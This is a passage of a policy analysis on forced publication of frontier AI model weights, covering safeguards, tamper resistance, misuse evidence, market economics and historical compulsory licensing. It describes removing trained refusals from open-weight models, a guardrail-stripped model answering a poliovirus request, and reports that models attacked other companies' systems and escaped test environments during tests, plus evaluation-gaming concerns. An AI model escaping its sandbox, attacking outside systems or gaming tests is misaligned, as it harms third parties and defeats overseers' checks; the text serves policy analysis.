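Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since these models need a lot of computing power and expertise. Someone who only wants to run a model faces a lower barrier. At $5 an hour per chip, renting the eight chips that can hold a model of Kimi K3's size costs $40 an hour, or $960 a day. A criminal gang could afford that, though the rental company might check the customer's identity.

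### Which safeguards travel with the weights?

| Safeguard | What happens to it on publication |
|---|---|
| Refusals that the developer trained into the model | They travel with the weights, but others can train them away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge, from leaving dangerous text out of its training data | They travel with the weights and are harder to undo |
| Filters on questions and answers | They stay with the service; the developer can publish a copy, but users can switch it off |
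| Identity checks and account bans | They stay with the service |
| Monitoring for misuse | It stays with the service |
| Corrections and recall | The developer can offer a new version but can't withdraw the old one |

According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training and data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

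*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered instead of refusing. The test does not show that the instructions would have worked.

MacCarthy points out that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But a developer that sells such a service can inspect a customer's training data and close the customer's account, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

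Forced publication would probably be more dangerous than voluntary publication of an equally capable model. A developer that plans to release its weights can choose the training data accordingly and test how the model behaves without safeguards. The developer of a closed model can instead rely largely on filters and monitoring, and an order to publish would remove these protections from a model designed to depend on them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

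### Can developers build safeguards that last?

The most promising method so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose lead author, Kyle O'Brien, also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million fragments of text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

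The filtering took only less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but Casper and colleagues note that it also threw out many harmless documents. The models could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, which is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web. They were also far smaller than current models such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

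Other results have been mixed. OpenAI's researchers found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and it may not suit hacking knowledge, because defenders need much of what attackers know. Even strong resistance may be inexpensive to overcome. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle might be finding suitable training data.

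Other researchers try to make safeguards durable after the main training. Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues find that the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to inconsistent testing, because each study chooses its own attacks and measures of success. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. Governments should be sceptical of claims that a defence makes a model safe to publish until outsiders have tested the defence in this way.

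A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can publish the model without those modules. Dario Amodei mentions research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The method would suit publication very well, but Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

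Both filtering and modules have to be in place before or during the main training, so a government that wanted to publish an existing closed model couldn't add them afterwards. It would have to pay for a new training run or rely on weaker defences.

### What could people do with an unprotected model?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while working on them. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

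The modified gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it wasn't a major advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, but it let outsiders examine the work. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method but not the decision to release the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

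The study is reassuring about gpt-oss but not about forced publication. OpenAI chose to publish a model weaker than one it was already selling. A government would presumably want the best closed model, with no stronger model on the market to compare it with.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the best test of whether language models help beginners in a real biology laboratory. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. People with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

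The trial does not support the fear that those models could turn beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with those models, or what anyone could do with newer ones. A government that wanted to publish a 2026 model would need a new trial.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, the same test it later gave to open-weight models. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 was the second to complete it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't mean either model could break into a well-guarded company. But plenty of real networks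 are poorly guarded, and attackers could use a published model against many of them at once without the developer being able to cut off their access.

Open weights have already caused some harm. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government report, notes that the models people use for this have well under 10 billion parameters. Publishing a frontier language model would therefore add little to this harm.

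Models can also cause harm by accident. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic have attacked other companies' systems during tests, and MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anything outside. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks from openness because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But if a published model turned out to behave badly, nobody could shut down every copy.

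### Does publication only bring the danger forward?

Publishing a model's weights adds almost no risk if an equally good open-weight model is already available. If the model is better than every open-weight one, publication adds the dangers that come from its extra capabilities.

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months. If an equal open-weight model would appear in five months anyway, forced publication seems to bring the danger forward by only five months. This is a good reason not to treat every release as a catastrophe, but those months still matter if people would use them to prepare.

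Suppose that a model can find many software flaws, and that attackers with free access to it would carry out two serious attacks a month until defenders fixed the flaws, which would take eight months. Suppose also that an equally capable open-weight model will appear in five months.

| What happens | Months in which attackers have the model and the flaws remain | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The government publishes the model now | 8 | 16 |
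| The model stays closed, and its developer helps defenders start fixing flaws now | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 |
| The model stays closed, but defenders do nothing until an equal model appears | 8 | 16, starting five months later |

In this example, publication causes ten extra attacks if defenders would have used the delay, and none otherwise. Anthropic tried to use such a delay in April, when it gave Mythos to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

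Publication could also speed up repairs, because every defender would have the model, not just a selected group. In the example, publication would have to cut the repair time from eight months to three to do no extra harm. That seems possible for a web browser that updates itself, but unlikely for hospital equipment or a power station, where owners must test a fix before installing it.

The delay could also be much longer than five months. China's proposed export controls could stop its developers, who produce most of the leading open-weight models, from publishing their best ones. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. American developers could publish models instead, but they might not publish one as good as the government's target. If no equal model appeared, publication would create a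 danger that might otherwise not exist for years.

A forced publication would change the comparison for later models too. Other developers could study the published model and build on it, so the next open-weight model would probably arrive sooner and be more capable. Officials would then compare that model with a higher baseline and might again find that it added little. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases. If each of five releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, the total increase would be:

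1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 61%

Officials should therefore also compare a model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available two years earlier.

The same release can be tolerable in one country and dangerous in another. Tse and colleagues weigh the model's abilities, its potential misusers and the setting of the misuse against society's ability to withstand the harm. A country is better able to withstand misuse if its DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences. But publication can't be limited to well-prepared countries, so a government that ordered it would be deciding for other countries too.

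### What would defenders and researchers gain?

The clearest example of a benefit comes from Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models hacked in July 2026. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts that online AI services blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers instead. A service can struggle to tell an investigator from an attacker, because both may ask about the same malicious code. A defender who has the weights can run the model without going through a service's filter.

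Running the model locally also keeps evidence of an attack inside the company. Defenders can adapt the model to their own software and keep using it during an attack that cuts their internet connection.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that secrecy didn't contain Mythos's abilities for long. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same software by combining older open-weight models, and the Japanese developer Sakana claimed that its Fugu system matched Mythos. These results suggest that attackers have more options than the restrictions on Mythos imply. But flaws are easier to find in software once someone has announced that they exist, so the comparison may overstate the older models' abilities.

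The same argument can be used against publication. If defenders can get the same results from models they already have, they gain little from the weights of a new one. The benefit and the danger of publishing a model both depend on how much better it is than what is already available, so advocates of publication can't consistently claim a large benefit and no extra danger. They have to argue that defenders would make better use of the improvement than attackers would.

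Publication would help researchers a great deal, because some of their work requires access to a model's internal calculations, which an ordinary online service doesn't provide. They could look for hidden flaws, check the developer's claims about safety and repeat each other's experiments on a model that doesn't change or disappear. DeepSeek's publication of R1 in 2025 led to independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

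Researchers who study voluntarily released open-weight models often have to assume that their findings also apply to the closed models that millions of people use. Forced publication of the closed models' weights would let them check, though they still couldn't reproduce the training without the data and code. A government could get much of this benefit by arranging access for selected researchers instead, since not every researcher needs a copy.

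Publication would also stop a government or company from switching the model off for everyone. Anthropic shut off access for everyone after Washington's June order because, as Khawam explains, it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Such an order could not have disabled a published model, which would reassure a hospital that depends on it but would also prevent a justified shutdown.

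### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amodei then set out his position on Anthropic's website. R Street had criticised restrictions earlier that month.

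The letter, Amodei and R Street agree on more than their argument might suggest. The letter admits that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever wanted to ban open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. R Street accepts that open models carry risks but doesn't think restricting them would help.

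They disagree mainly about who benefits from powerful models. The letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit. His example is biology, where someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

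Both sides may be right about different dangers. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and copy the fix at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, and having the model's weights wouldn't shorten most of that work. The letter's comparison with open-source software therefore works better for hacking than for biology. Even for hacking, the comparison is imperfect, because people can't read a model's weights and correct a faulty line as they can with software.

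They also disagree about what should happen before a release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter calls for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Amodei has the better argument on this point, because released weights can't be withdrawn once harm is proven. Waiting for proof makes sense for a product that the maker can recall.

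He isn't neutral, however. Axios notes that closed-model developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, say it could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Many of the letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts the files.

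R Street adds that restrictions on American models can backfire. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the June order, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction" of the American models. Users who lose a closed American model may switch to an open Chinese one over which Washington has less influence. R Street also reports that hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, which supports its claim that keeping only American models closed won't eliminate the danger. Publishing a better American model could still do harm, since those hackers would download that one too.

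MacCarthy agrees with the companies that banning open-weight models as a category would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test these models, which the Trump administration's voluntary reviews apparently leave out. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests.

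None of them proposes forcing a developer to publish. The letter defends a company's freedom to release its own weights, and that argument would not justify overriding a company that considers its model too dangerous to release.

### Which controls remain after release?

US export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 controls on the weights of advanced AI models excluded published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

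The abandoned rule shows how publishing one model could loosen controls on others. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model. The basic threshold for controls was 10²⁶ calculations. If the government had published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, the rule would not have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with fewer. The exemption made sense if the published model was a good substitute for the others, but a model trained with less computing power can still be better.

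Most users have to download the weights and run them on expensive chips, which supports Khawam's view that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a dangerous model could reach websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It wouldn't remove the copies people already had, but ordinary companies would stop using the model, and others would have to look for it on criminal markets. He compares this with gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

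The comparison is fair for crimes that need many offenders, such as fraud, but less convincing for a pandemic, because one group with one copy of the weights could be enough to cause it. A ban would also have little effect on a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre, or on hosting companies in countries that don't cooperate. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach them and wants an agreement with China on narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons.

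Platforms would also have to recognise the model. People can rename a file, modify it or combine it with another, and a website with a huge number of models can't test each one thoroughly. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying the original model from a modified version's weights alone. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights before release. These methods help investigators, but Tse and colleagues say people can defeat them with some effort.

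Stricter checks on users would make open weights less useful. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access. A government that published a model for everyone to use would defeat that purpose by requiring identity checks for downloads.

Controls on chips avoid this problem because they work whether or not a model's weights are public. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling. That would limit how many copies of a published model a hostile state could run and how much more it could train the model. These controls would do much less against a small group that needed only one server for a few days.

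## What would publication do to prices, competition and investment?

Publishing a closed model's weights would let any company with enough chips sell access to the model, so the price of access would probably fall towards the cost of running it. Customers would gain at the developer's expense, and the gain would be larger the longer the model would otherwise have stayed ahead of free alternatives. One unexpected publication would probably do little to discourage investment, but a standing rule requiring publication could stop developers from training their most expensive models.

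### Why the price would fall

Suppose running a model costs $2 per million tokens and its developer charges $15. The developer needs the difference to pay for training. After publication, another company could host the same model without having paid to train it, and make a good profit charging $10. A competitor could then charge $6, and so on until the price was only slightly above $2. The developer could match that price but would no longer recover its training costs.

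In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that open models on OpenRouter cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use. They attribute this to competition among hosts. Part of the gap probably exists because many open models are smaller and cheaper to run, so publishing the weights of a very large closed model wouldn't necessarily cut its price by as much.

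Two Chinese releases show how much the price of an open-weight model can vary. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 at $15, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used more tokens than most models for the same work, so a standard set of tests cost only 29% less on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost about a quarter as much on Grok 4.5, a closed model, as on K3. However, Moonshot set its price before it released the weights, when no other host could offer the model for less.

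A developer that lost its exclusive weights would still have a business. As Taboga points out, most customers buy a whole service rather than just a model. Many want a contract with a company they can hold responsible, or have connected the service to their own systems and would find it laborious to switch. The developer would also have a head start on its next model. But it would need enough computers to serve its customers. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. After a forced publication, customers would respond to such a shortage by moving to other hosts.

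### How much business do open models win?

OpenRouter's data show a large shift towards open models in 2026. Taboga estimates how many tokens its customers used each week, and how many of them came from the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
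| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four developers lost most of their share while their sales volume nearly tripled in six months. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives a smaller decline for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, from 55% in January to 33% in June. It links the new interest in open models to Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The restrictions can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese developers already had more than 45% of weekly use by April, according to the Manhattan Institute.

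Shares of tokens exaggerate how much money open models earn. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in an undated post that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter whose source he could classify (Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). Suppose that closed models still cost six times as much per token, as Nagle and Yue found in 2025. Open models' share of spending would then be:

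69.1 ÷ (69.1 + 30.9 × 6) ≈ 27%

In 2025 closed models had about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue.

OpenRouter also accounts for just under 1% of the market for running language models, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or hospital would. The data leave out ChatGPT-style subscriptions, where closed models are strong, and models that people run on their own computers, which are all open.

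After a forced publication, the developer might lose customers faster than the evidence from voluntary releases suggests, because customers could buy exactly the same model from a cheaper host without testing a new model or rewriting their instructions. Lower prices alone don't seem to attract many customers to a different model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower has only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, though a cheap model may be unpopular because it is worse.

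### How much would customers save?

The best-known estimate of savings is $24.8 billion for 2025. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. They calculated that switching all of these customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter. Scaling this up to the whole market gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion, depending on the method.

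These numbers are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from less than 1% of the market. They also include the entire price difference as a saving, even if a customer chose the closed model because it was more reliable or came with a better contract. But they leave out what companies gain by adapting open models to their own needs, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than the savings. They also cover only models that were already public, so they don't measure what publishing another one would add.

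Some large companies are nevertheless switching to open models. These models account for about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and the company expects that share to reach 80%, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. The company cites lower costs, more control over its data and a wider choice of suppliers.

Downloads are a poorer guide because one download might serve a million customers and another might sit unused on a student's laptop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old, which shows that new models spread quickly. It also notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of open-weight models.

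Much of what customers saved would be revenue the developer lost. Society as a whole would gain mainly from uses that had been too expensive before, and could lose if developers then built fewer good models.

### Which other companies would win or lose?

Publication could badly hurt companies other than its target. When Moonshot launched K3, shares of two Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% in Taboga's three-day window. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have many other businesses, lost about 1%. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. Company earnings reports and fighting between the United States and Iran fell in the same window, so Taboga doesn't claim that K3 caused these losses. But the pattern makes sense, because a small company that sells little except access to its model has the most to lose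 when a better one becomes free. If a government published OpenAI's best model to weaken OpenAI, it might hurt OpenAI's smaller rivals more than OpenAI itself.

Companies that own data centres would probably gain, since they could sell a frontier model they hadn't paid to develop. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have the computers and customers to do this. Publication could therefore make the market for models more competitive while strengthening the largest cloud companies.

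Chipmakers might gain as well. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% after R1's release because investors thought cheaper AI would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, as lower prices led people to use much more AI.

### What is a lead worth?

A developer can charge well above its running costs only until an equally good model is available for less. Suppose that a model earns $100 million a week during this lead and $20 million a week afterwards, mainly from customers who value the developer's service. Publication removes the lead, so each week that remains costs the developer $80 million:

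| Length of the lead | Loss if published at launch | Loss if published 13 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $560 million | $0 |
| 26 weeks | $2.08 billion | $1.04 billion |
| 52 weeks | $4.16 billion | $3.12 billion |

The most capable AI models usually hold their lead only briefly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for 352 days from March 2023, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

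Seven weeks is probably too short for this calculation. Epoch AI counts even a tiny difference in scores as a change of leader, and a developer can overtake itself, as OpenAI did when its o1 replaced o1-mini in the top position. The new leader is usually another closed model, whose developer also has training costs to recover. Prices depend more on how long an equally good open-weight model takes to appear, which has recently been several months.

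The table also leaves out how published weights would help competitors build their next models. But the weights wouldn't give them everything they need to catch up. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the most important ingredients of recent progress are complex training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises long tasks. These environments are easy to hide, and publishing the weights wouldn't reveal them.

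### Would developers stop investing?

If a government publishes a model by surprise, the public gets a model that the developer has already paid to train. Under a standing rule, developers know before training that they will lose exclusive control of the weights, and may decide not to build the model.

Take the model with a 26-week lead and suppose that it stays on sale for a year. It would earn:

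- if it stays closed: 26 × $100 million + 26 × $20 million = $3.12 billion
- if the government publishes it at launch: 52 × $20 million = $1.04 billion

If the model cost $1.5 billion to develop, the company would make a profit of $1.62 billion by keeping it closed but lose $460 million if it had to publish at launch, so it wouldn't build the model without compensation. If publication were only a risk, the project would still be worthwhile on average unless the chance of publication exceeded about 78%. But if the model cost $2.8 billion, a 15% chance would be almost enough to make the company abandon it. Companies would therefore abandon the most expensive projects first, including some that might have produced the best models.

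In the example, a rule that required publication only after 26 weeks would cost this developer nothing, because its lead would have ended by then. The public would also gain less, since an equally good model would already be available.

Developers choose which models to release, so their voluntary releases are weak evidence of how they would react to compulsion. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of that choice, concludes that the better a company's model is, the more the company gains from keeping it closed. The leading developers would therefore lose the most from a publication rule. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who publish anyway must expect longer-term benefits, but a company compelled to publish might not expect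 any.

Grogan would reply that there is little to lose. He thinks investment is already moving to companies that build products on top of models, and that training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, since DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million. But that figure comes from DeepSeek and excludes its earlier research and experiments. Investors also seem to disagree with him. They valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months after R1's release, and at $380 billion in February 2026. Grogan considers these valuations inflated, because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Even so, they show that one free competitor didn't drive investors away, though not what investors would do if every new model had to become free.

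### What happened when governments opened up inventions?

Governments have several times forced companies to share inventions, and economists have studied the effects. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones and made almost all the equipment. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents, including those on the transistor, to nearly everyone for free. The decree also barred Bell from entering other industries.

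Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical field that had as many citations before the lawsuit. New patents must cite the earlier ones they build on, so citations roughly measure how much an invention leads to others. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Companies that already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements didn't cite them more, which suggests that the decree caused the increase.

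But there was no increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a competitor with free access to the technology had almost nobody to sell to. Published weights could have the same weakness if customers kept getting their AI through a few companies' office software and cloud services.

After a 1956 antitrust decree made AT&T license its existing patents for free, the company kept spending a stable share of its revenue on research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, though it shifted its work towards telephones. This is limited evidence that AI developers would keep investing if they had to publish their weights. AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits covered its research, and it could still charge royalties on patents issued after the decree.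 More than half of the patents it licensed for free were mainly useful in industries where it didn't compete, whereas a frontier AI developer would lose control of its main product.

Once Bell expected the settlement, it also began delaying its pending patents so that they would be issued after the cut-off date and still earn royalties. AI developers would have the same reason to hold back a model if they knew that a publication rule was about to take effect or end.

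During the First World War the United States seized German-owned patents, and American companies could later license many of them. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared narrow fields of chemistry where Americans received these licences with fields where they didn't. American inventors later patented about 20% more in the licensed fields, although the increase took years to appear. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) found that German inventors also later patented about 28% more in the affected fields, perhaps because they faced more competition.

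Patents are an imperfect comparison with weights. A patent is already public, so a compulsory licence only gives permission to use it. A government can limit that permission to its own companies, require a royalty or let the permission expire, but it can't reliably do any of this once it has published secret weights. A company with a patent licence also has to build a factory and learn to make the product, whereas a host can start selling access to a published model the same day. Prices would therefore fall much faster than after a patent licence, but hosts that only resell a model don't invent anything.

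The Allies' seizure of industrial knowledge after Germany's defeat in 1945 resembles the publication of weights more closely, because it involved secrets. American and British teams inspected factories, copied documents and questioned staff. In August 1945 President Truman ordered the release of industrial information taken from the enemy, and the Commerce Department sold the resulting reports cheaply to anyone. The historian John Gimbel thought that a contemporary estimate of $10 billion for everything the Americans and British took might not be far wrong. But Douglas O'Reagan argues in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) that companies often got little from the reports, because much of the knowledge was in the heads of German engineers and workers.

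It is hard to tell how the programme affected innovation because there was no comparable group of companies whose secrets stayed safe. West German industry grew quickly in the 1950s, but it was also recovering from the war and receiving American aid. O'Reagan's point applies only partly to AI, because people can run published weights without the developer's engineers.

All three cases were one-off events, and two resulted from war. They suggest that a government can open up existing inventions without destroying the companies that made them. They don't show how companies would invest if they expected to lose every future invention in the same way.

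### Who would gain abroad?

A government that published weights would pay any compensation itself, but customers in every country would benefit from the lower prices. If 60% of a model's use were abroad, about 60% of the immediate savings would go to customers abroad. Countries with their own data centres would gain most because they could also host and adapt the model.

Foreign developers would get a free model to study but also a new free competitor. An American model could take customers from Chinese ones, which is part of the Manhattan Institute's case for regular American releases. That hope is reasonable, but an American model with restrictive terms might not win many customers back. Of large open releases, 81% of Chinese ones have very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

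### How might developers respond?

If a publication rule applied only to models on the market, a developer's easiest response would be to keep its best models in-house. It could use them for its own research or to train weaker models for sale, but customers would not get the strongest ones.

Developers could also make their weights less useful to others by moving more of a product's ability into search systems, private databases and specialised tools, which an order for weights would not cover. Many developers already sell such packages, and a rule would give them another reason to. The rule's effects would therefore depend heavily on exactly what developers had to publish. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a similar problem in the EU's exemptions for open-source models, where the regulator's definition of "open" shapes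 what developers choose to build. If a rule covered only models above a certain size, some developers would keep their models just below that size.

Some developers would consider moving abroad, but there is little evidence on how many. The companies' July open letter warned that restrictions on open models would drive innovation abroad, American Action Forum reports, but it objected to limits on publication, not to compelled publication. Bell's case doesn't help either, because Bell couldn't move its telephone network. A frontier developer would find it hard to leave the United States because it needs American chips, staff and investors. A smaller country would have less to keep a developer from leaving, and the developer could simply stop selling there.

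Developers might also release new models faster. Days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a widely used index. A company that can replace its model every few months loses less when an old one becomes public. But it has to keep investing in new models to do this, and requiring publication at launch would make that investment much less attractive.

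## Which arrangements stop short of forced publication?

A government can check a model for danger, protect its own access to one, or give the public a free alternative without forcing the publication of a company's weights. Some of the arrangements below end in publication, but usually because the developer agrees or the public has paid for the model.

| Arrangement | What the public or government gains | Who holds the weights | What can be reversed | Main legal risk |
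|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Independent findings about safety | The developer | The access, but not what evaluators have learned | Disputes over what they may publish |
| Escrow with a neutral custodian | Continued use if the developer fails or withdraws the model | The developer and the custodian | Everything until the release | Insolvency and export law |
| Antitrust protection in return for releases | New open-weight models on a schedule | Everyone, after each release | The protection, but not the releases | Cooperation that goes beyond the protection |
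| Staged or delayed release | Wider access, and perhaps the weights in the end | The developer, until the last stage | Every stage except publication | Little if voluntary; a takings claim if compulsory |
| Publicly funded open models | A model anyone can run and study | Everyone | Future funding | Mostly copyright in the training data |

### Inspection without a copy

When evaluators inspect a model on the developer's premises, both sides have secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. The two sides have a problem if these sets overlap:

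P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The evaluator also has secrets (P_E), and the owner needs to know some things about the evaluator's work (R_M). If those sets also overlap, each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. For example, the owner wants to watch the evaluator to make sure nobody abuses the access, but would learn the test questions by watching.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and it ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machines that run it.

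A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This takes no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. Hardware might eventually do the same job. Researchers have demonstrated an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip, but they could run only standard benchmarks, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture. An intermediary therefore looks more practical for now.

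As long as access is voluntary, evaluators have little power to insist on their terms, because a developer that dislikes them can refuse. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written legal duty to grant access could compromise the model's security.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their systems, training and safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

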